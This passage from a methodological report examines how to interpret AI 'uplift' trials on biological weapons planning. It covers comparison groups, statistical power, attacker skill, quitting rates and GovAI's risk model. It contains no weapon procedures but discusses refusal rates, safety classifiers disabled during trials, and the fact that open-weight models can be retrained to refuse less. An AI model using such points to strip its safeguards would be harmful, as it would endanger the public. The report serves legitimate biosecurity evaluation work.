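Other AI models are the closest substitutes for a new one. Some are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and nobody can withdraw it. Suppose 10 percent of people complete a task with search only, 25 percent with an existing open-weight model and 30 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over search, but only 5 over the existing model.

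Both numbers are correct. The 20 points measure how much AI overall has changed what people can do, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on defences. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs the 5 points, which measure what that release would change. For attackers who would otherwise use the open-weight model, attacker uplift is 5 points, so a result of 20 points from a search-only trial is not a lower bound on what the release adds.

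Not every attacker would use the open-weight model just because it exists, however. Some may lack the hardware or knowledge to run it, or never have heard of it. If half would use it and the other half would only search, their average success without the new model would be 17.5 percent, and the new model would add 12.5 points. A new model that is easier to use could also help people who never used the older one.

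Measuring only the difference from existing models can hide a large total increase. If four releases in a row each raise success by 5 points, from 10 percent to 30, no developer has to report more than 5 points, although AI has tripled the success rate. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this gradual shift in the reference point a "boiling frog" problem. Similarly, if two companies release equally capable models at once, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing beyond the other's, even if the two together add 20 points.

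Differences between models are also much harder to detect. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference between 10 and 30 percent. For a difference between 25 and 30 percent, it needs about 1,250 in each group, roughly 16 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial of realistic size that compares a new model with a recent one will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if the models differ.

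Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that studies should state which technology the AI replaces, and that each field could agree on a standard set of tools for comparison groups. One of them, discussing research on the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, noted that programmers already had code-completion tools before Copilot appeared. A biosecurity trial could include a group with search only, a group with the best open-weight model and a group with the new model, and report how the new model's group compared with each of the others. Later trials would need to keep the search-only group to measure the total help from AI.

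### A trial that compared two models

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial meant to answer the question about one more model. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether Beam, its first open-weight model, would help novices more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside firm recruited people with no background in science or technology and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting. Reflection excluded one other person, who did not finish.

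Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hypothetical biological weapon, using only the model they were given. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans with a scoring guide from Nemesys Insights, the firm that worked on Amazon's red-team study. Fourteen weighted pass-or-fail items made up 80 percent of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

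| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection describes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but adds that because of the small sample and the outlier, it can conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." It also notes that the difference was not statistically significant, that the task covered a single pathogen, and that a written plan does not test laboratory skill or access to materials. Combining the trial with other tests, Reflection judged that Beam does not materially add to what existing open-weight models make possible.

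Reflection hid the models' names, and everyone had a chatbot, so differences in expectation should have had little effect. This is a clear advantage over most uplift trials.

But no group worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much AI helps compared with having none. Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift is partly a claim about that comparison. The low scores give it some support. If a plan can't score below zero, a mean of 0.4 implies that Beam raised these ten people's scores by at most 0.4 points on average. The conclusion is weaker for Kimi K3, because one of ten participants wrote a plan that scored well above the rest, and without a search-only group we can't tell whether that person needed the model. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true share of high scorers anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. For Beam,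 with no high scores among ten, the share could still be as large as 31 percent.

Participants in both groups also had no search engine, which an attacker with either model would have. This could have lowered both groups' scores, because people couldn't check or supplement what the model told them. The trial therefore doesn't establish a firm upper limit on what an attacker could do with Beam and the internet together.

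Refusals may explain part of the difference between the models. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 percent. The two scored almost the same, at 61 and 60 percent, on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less, so a comparison of the models as released may not hold for attackers who retrain them.

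Even if a much larger trial of this design found that Beam added nothing to what people could do with Kimi K3, both models might still add a great deal to what people could do with a search engine. This is the possibility Heckman and colleagues warned about.

### Attackers with nobody to ask

There is a good reason to deny the comparison group help: many attackers work alone. Hong and colleagues chose their rules to simulate a novice who acquires laboratory skills "without external assistance". Someone planning a crime has strong reasons not to discuss it, and a person with no scientific training may not know any scientists. For that person, a comparison group without colleagues is more realistic than one with an expert on call, and allowing help would make the trial underestimate how much AI helps.

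The defence works best for the ban on personal contacts. It is weaker for the ban on posting in forums, because people ask strangers routine technical questions without saying why. Secrecy may also keep an attacker from using a chatbot whose developer can monitor conversations, and the attacker would then lose some of the model's help as well as a colleague's.

An attacker who works alone can still study in the evening or use a different model. In the invented example, a lone attacker who would otherwise run an open-weight model succeeds 25 percent of the time without the new model, so the new model adds 5 percentage points for that attacker, not 20. To defend 20 points as a lower bound on what the release adds, one would have to show that attackers have no colleagues and would not have used the models already available.

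## Checking whether attackers would use the model better than participants did

The lower-bound argument is strongest when it relies on attackers being better at using the model than participants were. That skill raises an attacker's chances only when they have the model, whereas more time or motivation can also help without it. If attackers get more out of the model than participants did and otherwise resemble the comparison group, the model helps them more than the trial measured.

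Attackers may also know more about the field than participants do, and that knowledge helps them with or without the model. Attacker uplift minus trial uplift is exactly

(attackers' assisted success − participants' assisted success) − (attackers' unaided success − the comparison group's unaided success).

The lower bound holds if the first bracket is at least as large as the second. Skill with the model adds only to the first, while knowledge of the field adds to both, so the effect of that knowledge on the lower bound depends on whether AI complements it or substitutes for it.

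### Novices who did worse than the models they used

The best evidence that participants don't use all the help a model can give comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight benchmark suites (fixed sets of test questions or computer tasks) and did no laboratory work.

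Ten of the novices had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six of the suites, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single task from the two remaining suites, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants with AI could choose among several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

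Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the comparison group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to 3.5 times. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the published interval is for an odds ratio and 4.16 fits those percentages as one. If so, we can set aside the problem noted earlier, that people who already score above 24 percent cannot become 4.16 times as accurate.

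The novices with AI were ahead on seven of the eight suites, but the models alone often scored higher than they did. On molecular biology questions, participants with AI scored 25.3 percent and the models alone scored 49.2 percent. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42.2 and 60.5 percent. Copying a model's answers takes no knowledge of biology, so an attacker no more skilled than the participants would score about 24 points higher than they did on the molecular biology questions by doing so.

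Participants had reasons not to make full use of the models. According to Zhang and colleagues, 83 percent tried to verify the models' answers, about half were unsure which model to believe, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most of the people answering the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. An attacker would care more about getting the right answer but wouldn't necessarily know better when to trust a model. Someone who checks everything because a mistake would ruin the project might also trust the models too little.

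The models alone did not outscore participants on every test. On questions about human pathogens, participants with AI scored 41.3 percent and the average model scored 41.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, participants scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1. A few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early to limit the problem, but the participants' lead there is still weaker evidence than the other results.

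A person's contribution may also shrink as models improve. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post that proposes testing people and models together, uses chess as an example. Computers overtook the best human players by 2005, and for a couple of years a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the person no longer added anything. If some of the tasks in uplift trials follow the same pattern, the model's score on its own will become a reasonable estimate of what a competent attacker could achieve with the model. This applies only to tasks that a model can finish by itself, which excludes laboratory work unless the attacker has a robot to do it.

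### The gap over time, and what experts could do already

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. The AI group's scores rose over time on most suites, while the comparison group's barely changed. So the gap widened during the task, which fits the lower-bound argument that somebody who worked a little longer would get more help from the AI.

However, four of the six question suites allowed only an hour and a half per task, and participants could stop when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. The flat line therefore can't show what months of study would achieve.

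The only task on which AI did not help was the long virology task, which allowed 13 hours. The comparison group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone received the scientific paper on which the researchers had based the task, so nobody had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the result. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from AI helping people find the right source, which a persistent attacker might do without AI. But only about 15 people did the task, and their backgrounds in programming and science differed.

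Experts' scores give a rough idea of what training achieves without AI. Zhang and colleagues had these scores for four suites, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But an expert starts far above the comparison group. The table applies the one-assumption bound from earlier in the report to an attacker with an expert's knowledge, assuming this attacker would do at least as well with AI as the novices did.

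| Questions | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Guaranteed uplift for an expert, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | 5.5 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | 10.3 |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 |

The novices gained 22.6 points on the virology questions and 30.9 on the human pathogen questions. The 30.9-point gain is a lower bound for experts only if they would score at least 61.9 percent with AI, about 20 points more than the average model scored alone. Experts might reach that score by catching the models' mistakes, but the study did not test experts with AI.

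The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes. With equal time, the experts would probably have scored higher unaided, and the guaranteed uplift would be even smaller.

### Heavier use in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with 153 novices also suggests that participants left some of the AI's help unused. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although their training had covered image tools and the work involved judging by eye whether cells were healthy.

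The participants who came closest to using the models fully did not clearly succeed more often, so these results don't clearly support the conclusion that an attacker who did so would have done better. Hong and colleagues estimated that heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For uploading images, the estimate was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

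These results make the elicitation premise less certain, but they don't refute it. The interval for heavier use includes more than a doubling of the odds of success. People whose experiments keep failing have more reason to ask for help, so a useful model could appear useless when researchers compare heavy users with light ones. Token counts are also a poor measure of whether someone asked good questions. Researchers could avoid these problems by giving randomly chosen members of the AI group more training and checking whether they succeed more often.

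There is little evidence that practice alone improves results. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI helped people with more or less experience of language models (p = 0.12), though they had few participants for such a test. The software developers in METR's study, described below, showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with a new AI coding tool.

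By contrast, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which gains from AI varied greatly with skill in using it. Participants studied a technical subject by themselves, with either traditional resources or a language model. Access to the model raised average performance, but individual gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and verify the model's answers, and not on their grades or prior knowledge. People who were good at this gained far more than average, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. The experiment did not assign this skill at random, so it may stand in for patience or general ability. If the skill itself matters, an attacker who has it would gain more than an average volunteer, and one who lacks it might gain nothing.

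### Help that attackers might not get

Trials can also give participants more help using the model than an attacker would have. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The comparison group couldn't apply the training, so only the AI group could benefit from it. An attacker could take a similar course, but some would not.

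The companies' models also ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Leaving these out makes sense because researchers want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But an attacker who uses the public version may be refused help that participants received. Attackers' assisted success could then be lower than the participants', and both the lower-bound argument and the weaker one-assumption bound could fail.

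Zhang and colleagues' study does not clearly show how much safeguards reduce uplift. In an automated analysis of participants' written notes, 89.6 percent of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but some may have met refusals without mentioning them. In the researchers' separate test of models working alone, two of four models refused most or all of the requests in the long virology task, so the score for models alone on that task reflects their safeguards as well as their ability.

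A trial of a model without safeguards can support a lower bound for attackers who have an equally capable model that also lacks safeguards. For other attackers, researchers need to estimate how often safeguards would block the help that participants received.

### Does AI replace skill or reward it?

Attackers choose their own projects, and people who have studied biology are more likely to attempt a biological attack. Attackers may therefore be more skilled in the field than the novices in a trial. Economists have run many experiments on AI at work, and the results differ on whether more skilled or less skilled workers gain most.

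In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped less experienced and less skilled customer-support workers most. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises a similar result from a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 could handle well, consultants who had performed below average improved by 43 percent with it, and stronger ones by 17 percent. These percentages are relative to each group's starting score, so the stronger group would have needed to start about two and a half times as high to gain as many points. If attackers were like the stronger consultants and trial participants like the weaker ones, the trial would overstate attacker uplift.

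Entrepreneurs in Kenya showed the opposite pattern. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied small-business owners who could ask an AI for advice. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* reports that those in the top quarter by prior ability raised their revenue by 15 percent. Weaker entrepreneurs lost revenue and profit, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research. Stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to act on advice that suited their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations.

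The type of task may explain much of the difference. A support worker answers questions that others have answered before, so the assistant can supply what a beginner lacks. A business owner has to decide which suggestions fit a situation the model has little information about, and a poor choice costs money. Answering biology questions is more like support work, while running a long project is more like running a business, because someone has to choose among plausible suggestions and recognise the wrong ones. If so, a novice-only trial on biology questions would tend to overstate how much the model helps skilled attackers with those questions, and might understate how much it helps them with the project as a whole.

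Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in their laboratory trial and found none. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture about equally well without AI (odds ratio 1.95) and with it (1.84). Prior biology experience did not significantly change the effect of AI. But all the participants were close to beginners, so the trial can't show how much a trained biologist would have gained.

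### Experienced developers who lost time

AI may even hinder highly skilled people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers could still choose not to use it.

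Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed people down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer said AI could never do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Others said it helped with tools they had never used before, which suggests that on familiar tasks AI was a substitute for knowledge they already had.

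The trial also weakens the assumption that a motivated person with a model does at least as well as they would alone. These developers earned $150 an hour, were working on projects they cared about, and could ignore the AI. They kept using it because they thought it was helping. An attacker could also mistakenly think the AI was helping. However, a slower developer still finishes the task, and the trial did not measure whether AI made anyone fail.

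The result is already out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Another 47 developers, who were new, took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect, but the change among the returning developers suggests that a finding about skilled people can reverse within a year as the tools improve.

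METR calls its new estimate a likely "lower-bound" on the true effect because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, not because of participants' effort or motivation. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

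This supports a lower bound better than a general claim about motivation does, because it identifies what the estimate leaves out and why that makes it too small. It doesn't apply directly to misuse trials, because researchers choose the tasks. But recruitment could have a similar effect if people who rely heavily on AI are reluctant to join a trial that might put them in the comparison group. These people may be good at using models, and a trial without them would underestimate the uplift for equally skilled attackers.

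### Trials with trained biologists

Results from biologists are more relevant to skilled attackers than results from developers, and recent ones mostly show that AI helps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that experts with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference was statistically significant, though graders judged none of the biologists' plans fully viable.

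The biologists in the Mythos Preview card gained 27 points with AI, more than twice the roughly 12 points that Zhang and colleagues' novices gained. But the biologists' scores rose by a factor of 1.7, compared with about 3.5 for the novices. Neither comparison shows who benefits more, because the two groups had different tasks, models and graders. The results do show that a model can still add a lot to what trained people can do, since the biologists scored only 0.37 without AI and had plenty of room to improve.

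In a fair comparison, experts and novices would do the same task in the same trial. OpenAI's 2024 trial came close to this, and its experts gained more from GPT-4 than its students did. A larger gain for experts would support the lower-bound argument for skilled attackers, but with only 25 people in each group, the difference between the gains could easily be due to chance.

In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the effects of an unfamiliar hazard. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, though the difference was not significant. Some users were misled by the models' false statements. General training in biology may not be enough to catch a model's errors on a topic the user has never studied.

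All of these tasks were done in writing. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, where knowing which suggestions to reject might matter most.

### Judging the direction for a given attacker and task

The table compares the attacker separately with the AI group and the comparison group in four cases, to judge whether a trial's uplift is too high or too low for that attacker. These judgements are inferences from the evidence above, not results of any one trial.

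| Attacker and task | With the model, compared with the AI group | Without it, compared with the comparison group | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who is good at using models, on questions that models answer well | Better | About the same | Probably holds |
| Novice facing safeguards that the trial switched off | Possibly worse | About the same | May fail |
| Trained biologist, on questions that training is enough to answer | Somewhat better | Much better | Probably fails |
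| Trained biologist, on a long project in which models often make mistakes | Much better | Better | Could go either way |

In a hypothetical trial, 10 percent of novices succeed without AI and 30 percent succeed with it, an uplift of 20 points. If the model alone would succeed 45 percent of the time, a novice who learns to follow its answers gains 35 points. A biologist who succeeds half the time without AI would have to succeed at least 70 percent of the time with it for the trial's uplift to be a lower bound. Copying the model's answers would lower the biologist's success rate to 45 percent, so they can reach 70 percent only by combining the model's knowledge with their own.

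Researchers can measure whether people can do that. A trial with novices and experts, each with and without AI, would show how uplift changes with knowledge of the field. Giving half of the people with AI extra training in using it would show how uplift changes with skill at using models. On four of their suites, Zhang and colleagues already had every group needed for the first comparison except experts with AI.

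## Counting changes in who attempts an attack and who gives up

Everyone in an uplift trial has agreed to attempt the task, and most have an incentive to continue. Hong and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who were available for all eight weeks of their laboratory trial, paid them by the hour and added a completion bonus. Attackers decide for themselves whether to start and whether to continue. AI may change both decisions, but a trial can't show how when it fixes them through recruitment and incentives.

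### Uplift per attempt and total uplift

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose attackers would make 10 attempts a year without AI, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and 30 with AI, each with a 3 percent chance. Expected successes then rise from 0.2 to 0.9 a year. Uplift per attempt, the factor by which AI multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1.5. Total uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies expected successes, is 4.5 because the number of attempts also triples.

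Let N₀ be the number of attempts without AI and p₀ their success rate, and let N₁ and p₁ be the same quantities with AI. As a difference, total uplift is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁.

The term N₀(p₁ − p₀) is the number of successes AI adds to attempts that would have happened anyway, 0.1 in the example. The term (N₁ − N₀)p₁ is the number the extra attempts add, 0.6 in the example. A trial provides evidence about the success rates but not about the number of extra attempts.

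A person who would not have tried without AI had no chance of succeeding without it, so their entire chance of success with AI is uplift. For this person, the one-assumption bound equals the success rate of the trial's AI-assisted group, but it still assumes that they do at least as well with the model as participants did. That assumption may not hold, because someone who starts only because a chatbot makes the project look easy is probably less committed than other attackers and may quit after the first failure.

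Newcomers can also make the average success rate misleading. Suppose AI raises the success rate of the original 10 attempts from 2 to 5 percent and draws in newcomers who make another 40 attempts, with a 1 percent success rate. The expected number of successes is again 0.9, but the average success rate falls from 2 to 1.8 percent, even though AI has made each of these people more likely to succeed.

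### Why people start, and what they would otherwise do

Some risk models treat the number of attempts as a separate quantity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI, then uses experts' judgement to estimate how AI changes each factor in the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) combines the time novices would invest with their chance of success given that time, and counts an effort as an attempt only if it lasts at least two weeks. It assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, which leaves out people who start because a chatbot gives them confidence or who switch from another kind of attack.

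GovAI assumes in its bioterrorism model that a sufficiently capable AI would double the rate at which people without a biology PhD attempt an attack. The reasoning is that a person who expects three months of work and a 20 percent chance of success is more likely to begin than one who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Forecasts in a survey that GovAI used ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts a year per million science graduates, and some respondents may have misread the question.

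Making one kind of attack easier may not draw many people to it. Biosecurity practitioners interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* say that attackers choose the weapon most likely to achieve their goal, which for almost any goal is a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. AI makes these easier too, so biology may remain a poor choice. Participants in a biology trial can't show this preference because they can't choose a different project.

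AI could also lead an attacker to abandon a plan that would have worked. Suppose an attacker has a simple plan with a 40 percent chance of success, and a chatbot persuades them to try a far more destructive one that succeeds 2 percent of the time with AI and never without it. A trial of the destructive plan would measure an uplift of 2 points, even though the attacker's overall chance of success has fallen by 38 points. Expected harm falls by half if the destructive plan would do ten times as much harm as the simple one, but rises fivefold if it would do a hundred times as much.

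Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how much AI will help. In the laboratory trial, participants without access to AI gained confidence in it, while those with access lost confidence. If attackers are similar, some may start projects because of a chatbot's reputation and give up after using it. But experience doesn't always correct the mistake. The METR developers still wrongly thought that AI had saved them time after they had used it.

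### Who keeps going

Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or fell short of the attendance standard, 12 in the comparison group and 13 in the AI group. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. AI therefore had no visible effect on persistence, but pay may have kept some people from quitting.

Hong and colleagues found that a larger share of the AI group started the tasks. This suggests that AI makes it easier to begin, which could matter for attackers too. However, part of the difference may come from virus production, because more of the AI group had qualified to attempt it. A paid participant already in a laboratory also risks nothing by starting another task, whereas an attacker may fear getting caught.

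Real novices would probably quit much sooner than the participants in the laboratory trial. GovAI estimates that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32 percent would put in three months, 16 percent six months and 8 percent a year. The estimate draws on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership as a rough check. By this rule, half of the people who lasted one month would last two, whereas 84 percent of the trial's participants met the attendance standard over eight weeks, although they came for only four hours a day.

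The table shows how quitting could change uplift if 10 percent of people who keep going succeed without AI and 30 percent succeed with it. It assumes that those who quit would have been as likely to succeed as those who stay.

| Keep going without AI | Keep going with AI | Unaided success | Assisted success | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10 |
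| 50% | 80% | 5% | 24% | 19 |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 9% | 4 |

A trial that pays everyone to stay would measure the 20-point uplift in the top row. That overstates the uplift in every other row, including the one where AI encourages people to persist. The ratio of assisted to unaided success is 3 when the same share quits with and without AI, but 4.8 when AI keeps more people going.

Quitting also changes the earlier result for a model that only makes people faster, cutting the average time from 400 hours to 200, where the trial uplift was 21.9 points. Suppose now that attackers are equally likely to quit in any hour, with or without AI, and would work h hours on average if they never finished. Their chance of finishing before they quit is

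h/(h + 400) without AI, and

h/(h + 200) with AI.

The difference between these is at most about 17 points, so the trial uplift is not a lower bound for any group of attackers who quit in this way. But uplift also fades more slowly as attackers become more persistent. AI would add less than 1 point if everyone worked exactly 2,000 hours, but 7.6 points if they worked 2,000 hours on average before quitting, because some would quit early and AI would let more of them finish before they did.

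GovAI's survey suggests that this matters in practice. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of producing a virus after three months of effort, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year. The few people who would persist for a year account for 63 percent of the predicted successes. AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months in order to raise the overall success rate much.

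Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that laboratory trials may understate uplift because real attackers have more time, motivation and grit. They add that trials may also overstate it by supplying infrastructure that an attacker would have to obtain. These two errors can apply to different people. A committed attacker might work far longer than any participant, while a typical novice might give up before having the working laboratory that participants were given at the start.

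The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons, then gave up and made a chemical weapon instead. A chatbot might have kept the biological project going by solving the cult's problems, or it might have led the cult to switch to chemical weapons sooner by explaining the difficulties early. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, so apparent difficulty can discourage a group without stopping it.

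Such cases can't establish how often attackers give up, because the record is incomplete. GovAI cites a history of the twentieth century that found 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons. In eight of those cases, the terrorists acquired one. That 57 percent success rate is probably too high, since people who lose interest after a month leave little trace.

### Many novices or a few experts

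People who worry most about novices argue that they far outnumber experts. Others reply that experts are much more likely to succeed and perhaps more likely to try. GovAI's model quantifies both arguments for individuals and groups of up to five people. The table gives its central estimates and the implied share of expected attacks from each category of people. The shares allow for obstacles outside the laboratory by assuming that two-thirds of capable PhDs and one-third of other capable people overcome them.

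| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to produce a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to produce a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
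| Share of expected attacks, without AI | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of expected attacks, with AI | 18% | 63% | 19% |

The figures with AI describe a hypothetical system that passes GovAI's thresholds, not a current model. On these figures, AI makes novices, rather than experts, the source of most of the risk. The expected number of attacks rises by a factor of 7.9. It would rise by a factor of 4.7 if AI didn't make anyone more likely to try, so a large part of the total uplift comes from assuming that it does, which no trial has tested. GovAI's own simulation puts the yearly chance of a resulting epidemic at 0.15 percent without AI and about 1 percent with it, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap.

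The importance of novices also depends on how AI's help varies with skill. If AI doubled everyone's success rate and changed nothing else, it would add three times as many expected attacks by PhDs as by science graduates. The model's result differs because it is based on the assumption that AI raises graduates' success rate elevenfold, which makes AI a strong substitute for skill.

Evidence is mixed on which attackers AI helps most. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, OpenAI's early tests of GPT-4 indicated that the model's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* draws nearly the opposite lesson from past weapons programmes, that AI's usefulness will depend on what an attacker can already do and absorb. In the cybersecurity risk models of *Toward Quantitative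 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI does not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse.

Experts also disagree about how many people could already succeed. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated tens of thousands, and the other fewer than a hundred. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorised work in a laboratory at night. The expert with the lower estimate thought about 1,000 people in universities had suitable access, but only 40 to 70 could manage the difficult step. If he is right, a model that helped only with that step could increase the number of capable people at least fourteenfold without helping any novices.

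It may also make sense to study experts first, even if novices eventually matter more. By the time AI can guide a beginner through a whole project, it has probably already been helping trained people with the steps that stopped them. In GovAI's model, raising only the PhDs' success rate from 20 to 40 percent would increase expected attacks by 70 percent, and a trial that recruited only novices could miss that increase entirely.

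## Deciding what bound a result supports

To turn a trial result into a claim about attackers, an analyst must decide who the attacker is, how much to allow for chance, and what that attacker could achieve without AI. The following order keeps these decisions separate, and it works best if the analyst makes as many of them as possible before seeing the results.

1. Name the attacker and the task. Specify the attacker's training, hours, equipment and outside help, and which step of an attack the task represents.
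2. Take the lower end of the confidence interval for assisted success, not the observed rate.
3. If the task is of interest only because its result stood out, widen the interval to allow for the other tasks in the trial.
4. Estimate the attacker's unaided success on the task, and use the top of the plausible range.
5. Subtract the figure in step 4 from the lower end of assisted success. This is the one-assumption bound.
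6. State the assumption in the conclusion: attackers with the model succeed at least as often as participants with the model did.

The comparison group's success rate matters only as evidence for step 4.

### Working through the cell-culture result

In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI appeared to help most with cell culture. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so the attacker in step 1 must already have a comparable one. Suppose this attacker is also a novice but has more time than the participants.

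In the AI group, 53 of 77 people succeeded, or 68.8 percent. If we accept that rate for now, the bound is 68.8 percent minus the attacker's unaided success rate. It equals the trial uplift of 13.6 points only if the attacker would succeed 55.3 percent of the time without AI, as the comparison group did. The bound is 28.8 points for an attacker who would succeed 40 percent of the time without AI, 8.8 points for one who would succeed 60 percent of the time, and zero for one who would succeed 68.8 percent of the time.

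The larger bounds are harder to defend because they apply to someone who would do worse than the comparison group without AI but as well as the AI group with it, such as a person who would soon give up without a chatbot. The lower-bound argument is usually about an attacker at least as capable as the participants in every respect, and for that attacker the bound can be at most 13.6 points.

Step 2 allows for luck in who took part, since another 77 volunteers might have succeeded less often. Hong and colleagues use Wilson's method for the interval around each group's success rate. Its lower limit is

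[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 53/77 and n = 77, the limit is 57.8 percent, 11 points below the observed rate. For an attacker who would do as well unaided as the comparison group, the bound shrinks from 13.6 points to 2.5. It disappears for anyone who would succeed more than 57.8 percent of the time unaided.

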